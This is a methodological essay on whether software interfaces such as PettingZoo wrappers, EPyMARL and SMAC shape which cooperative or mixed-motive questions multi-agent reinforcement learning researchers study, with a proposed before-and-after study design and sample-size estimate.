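No published study seems to have measured whether an environment interface changes the topics researchers choose. The nearest work describes how scientists use software in general. Wu and Murray (2026), in *The software space of science*, analysed mentions of 520 programs in 1.3 million papers from 2004 to 2021. For each field and program, they calculated

RCA = (the program's share of software mentions in the field) / (its share of software mentions in all fields)

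A value of 2 means the program's share in that field is twice its share overall. Wu and Murray linked programs that the same fields favour and found eight clusters. They also found that fields are settling on common sets of tools. Tools can persist despite known faults. For example, geneticists still use Excel years after others publicised that its default settings turn the gene name SEPT2 into a date.

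The same calculation would probably show that papers on social dilemmas tend to use Melting Pot and papers on teamwork tend to use SMAC. We would see this pattern whether the tools had attracted researchers to the questions or researchers had picked tools to fit questions they already had. A causal claim needs evidence that can distinguish between these explanations.

### Other reasons to study teams

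Shared rewards make results easier to evaluate. Gorsane and colleagues point out that a team has only one return to track, so the statistical methods of single-agent research carry over directly. Du and colleagues note that mixed-motive games also have many equilibria that leave everyone worse off than necessary, so agents can learn successfully and still reach a bad outcome.

However, Du and colleagues also note that individual rewards are easier to learn from, because a shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. This difficulty may have attracted researchers. Three of the four most common algorithms in Gorsane and colleagues' sample (QMIX, VDN and COMA) were designed to address it. Teamwork may have been popular because it combined a hard learning problem with a simple way to measure performance.

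Applications could also explain the preference. Singh and colleagues mention resource allocation, network routing and traffic signals as problems that suit a shared reward, and Papadopoulos and colleagues add warehouses, air traffic and search and rescue. An organisation that owns a whole fleet of robots has an obvious reason to pay for research on teams. But a paper's introduction is weak evidence of motive, since authors write it partly to justify a choice they have already made. Gorsane and colleagues' dataset records the authors' labs but not who funded them, so it can't show whether funders favour teamwork. The papers' funding acknowledgements would be a place to start.

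Computing demands explain less about which environments researchers choose than one might expect. SMAC is among the most computationally demanding multi-agent environments, yet it became the most popular. Researchers typically trained each algorithm 10 to 20 times on earlier StarCraft tasks, but only about five times on SMAC. Gorsane and colleagues suggest that SMAC's computing demands were the reason. If so, researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence rather than switch to an environment that needed less computation.

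Training time may be more of an obstacle for Melting Pot. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) reports training times of 6 to 12 hours for 12 million steps in VMAS, a simple physics simulator, and 18 to 24 hours for 6.4 million steps in Melting Pot. Each step in Melting Pot therefore took roughly three to seven times as long, partly because VMAS ran on five parallel workers and Melting Pot on two. The paper studies communication between agents, and it chose its environments to suit that question despite the longer training in Melting Pot. It rejected SMAC because agents can win many of its battles without communicating.

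Most of SMAC's designers were working on teamwork before they built it. QMIX, a 2018 paper on teamwork, had six authors, all of whom were among the ten who introduced SMAC a year later.

Researchers who adopted SMAC afterwards may have had other reasons. SMAC came with PyMARL, a training framework with several standard algorithms ready to run, and Gorsane and colleagues say many authors consider SMAC a fair basis for comparison because of this. This is the best support in their counts for the idea that tooling steers research. But everyone in the sample was studying cooperation, so it could show at most that PyMARL steered them towards a particular team benchmark.

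### Cases that don't fit

Researchers don't simply study whatever a common interface offers. Most of PettingZoo's original environments were competitive, and its designers added a set of cooperative games to balance them. Yet Papadopoulos and colleagues, who had set out to study cooperation, connected 49 PettingZoo tasks to the EPyMARL family of tools and used only three in their own benchmark, all of them cooperative.

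PettingZoo's launch is a weaker test for mixed-motive problems. Many of its competitive games were board and card games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It offered much less for researchers studying bargaining or shared resources.

Research on social dilemmas did not need a shared interface standard to grow. Leibo and colleagues published the first grid-based dilemmas in 2017, others added Cleanup in 2018, and an open-source version followed in 2019, a year before PettingZoo appeared. But Leibo works at Google DeepMind, which can afford to build its own environments, and a count of published papers would miss any students who gave up for lack of an interface.

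Research on language models provides a third counterexample, though it can be read in two ways. Vaid's study of how cheating spreads and the dining philosophers experiments both ran on custom code. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used Google DeepMind's role-playing library rather than one of the older MARL libraries. Hu and colleagues confirm that environments for language models lack standard protocols. Researchers who care about conflict and cheating may build whatever they need, or these topics may have attracted research because no standard with a single team reward discouraged work on them. The second explanation supports the interface claim, and these studies can't rule it out.

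Some new work on language models reuses older environments. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, includes the established team games Hanabi, Overcooked, and Knights Archers Zombies (from PettingZoo). It also adapts three classic social dilemmas as mixed-motive games. Older environments still influence which games are ready to use, but they did not stop the designers from including both team and mixed-motive games.

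### Comparing topics before and after a wrapper

A better test would look for a moment when one class of environment became easier to use. The Farama Foundation released version 1.0 of its Shimmy conversion library in April 2023, according to its *Announcing Shimmy 1.0* (2023). The foundation's *Shimmy Compatibility Wrappers* page lists Melting Pot, with more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios, among the environments the library converts. Anyone whose training code already worked with PettingZoo could now try Melting Pot's social dilemmas without writing a converter.

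The simplest design compares Melting Pot with a similar set of mixed-motive games that got no wrapper. Let Y be the percentage of all MARL papers that study a mixed-motive question in a given class of environment. The estimated effect is

(Y_wrapped, after − Y_wrapped, before) − (Y_unwrapped, after − Y_unwrapped, before)

Suppose the wrapped class rises from 2% to 5% and the unwrapped class from 3% to 4%. The estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. Subtracting the unwrapped class's change removes the effect of anything that raised interest in both classes equally, such as a new source of funding.

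This design can confuse a change of tool with a change of topic. Suppose researchers who already study social dilemmas, and who account for 1% of all papers, move from the unwrapped games to Melting Pot. Melting Pot's class gains a percentage point and the unwrapped class loses one, so the formula again gives 2, even though nobody has changed topic. Clean comparison classes are also scarce. The Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments* page lists wrappers for SMAC, SMACv2 and Google Research Football, so popular team games became easier to use as well.

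Comparing two groups of researchers would avoid most of this. The wrapper saved effort mainly for researchers whose code already worked with PettingZoo, so they can be compared with researchers whose code was incompatible. Y would be the percentage of each group's papers on mixed-motive questions in any environment, so switching from one social dilemma to another would not count as a change. The people who classify the papers should see them with all software names removed, since they might otherwise label a paper "mixed-motive" just because it mentions Melting Pot.

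The competing explanations predict different results:

| If topics depend mainly on | Mixed-motive work should |
|---|---|
| The interface | Rise after the release, mostly among people with compatible code |
| Ease of analysis | Stay about the same in both groups |
| Funding or fashion | Rise in both groups, following grants or contests |
| Computing costs | Stay about the same until a faster version appears |
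| Questions people already had | Follow its earlier trend, with no change at the release |

Several years of data from before the wrapper's release are essential, because developers tend to write wrappers for environments that are already becoming popular. If mixed-motive work was already growing faster among PettingZoo users, a study without the earlier data would wrongly attribute that faster growth to the wrapper.

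The date from which to count is uncertain. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* show that the installation script for Melting Pot was still failing after an update in July 2023 and needed another fix. A study that counted from the April announcement would include months in which the wrapper saved little effort. Papers also take a year or more to write, so any effect would appear when language models were already drawing people away from older kinds of MARL. If they drew more people from one group than the other, the comparison would be biased.

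The release of *EPyMARL 2.0*, which let users keep agents' rewards separate and added support for PettingZoo, is a second event to study. It is a more direct test because it concerns the reward format itself. But the release also made team games easier to use by adding SMACv2 and SMAClite, a lighter version of SMAC. A researcher would have to check people's code to see who switched `common_reward` off, and then determine whether their research questions had changed or only their settings.

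### Data and sample size

Gorsane and colleagues have published their database, and Singh and colleagues extended it to December 2022, just before Shimmy's release. The extended database would be a good starting point for the "before" period. Papers published after that date still need classifying, as do non-cooperative papers from the second half of 2022, because Singh and colleagues covered only cooperative work.

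People's code could show which software they used. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, linked a near-complete archive of public code to two large catalogues of scientific papers, with 71.1 million connections. Code shows more reliably than text whether someone used a program. Wu and Murray warn that software which searches papers for program names often can't distinguish use from mere mention or tell similar names apart. "SMAC", for instance, is also the name of a program for tuning algorithms. But public code is a biased record because it leaves out companies that keep theirs private. It may include some projects that people abandoned before writing a paper, which would help show where they got stuck.

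The biggest problem may be the number of papers. Shimmy's listing on ecosyste.ms shows 173 stars, a rough sign that few people used it. Suppose about 5% of papers in each group ask a mixed-motive question, and that there are n papers in each group in each period. The 95% margin of error on the estimated effect is then about

1.96 × √(4 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n)

With 200 papers per group and period, the margin of error is 6 percentage points, so the study could miss a doubling from 5% to 10%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 papers per group and period, or more than 7,000 in total. The true margin would be wider, because papers by the same person tend to be on the same topic. Gorsane and colleagues annotated 75 papers by hand for their main analysis, so a study this large would probably need a language model to classify the papers, with people checking a sample.
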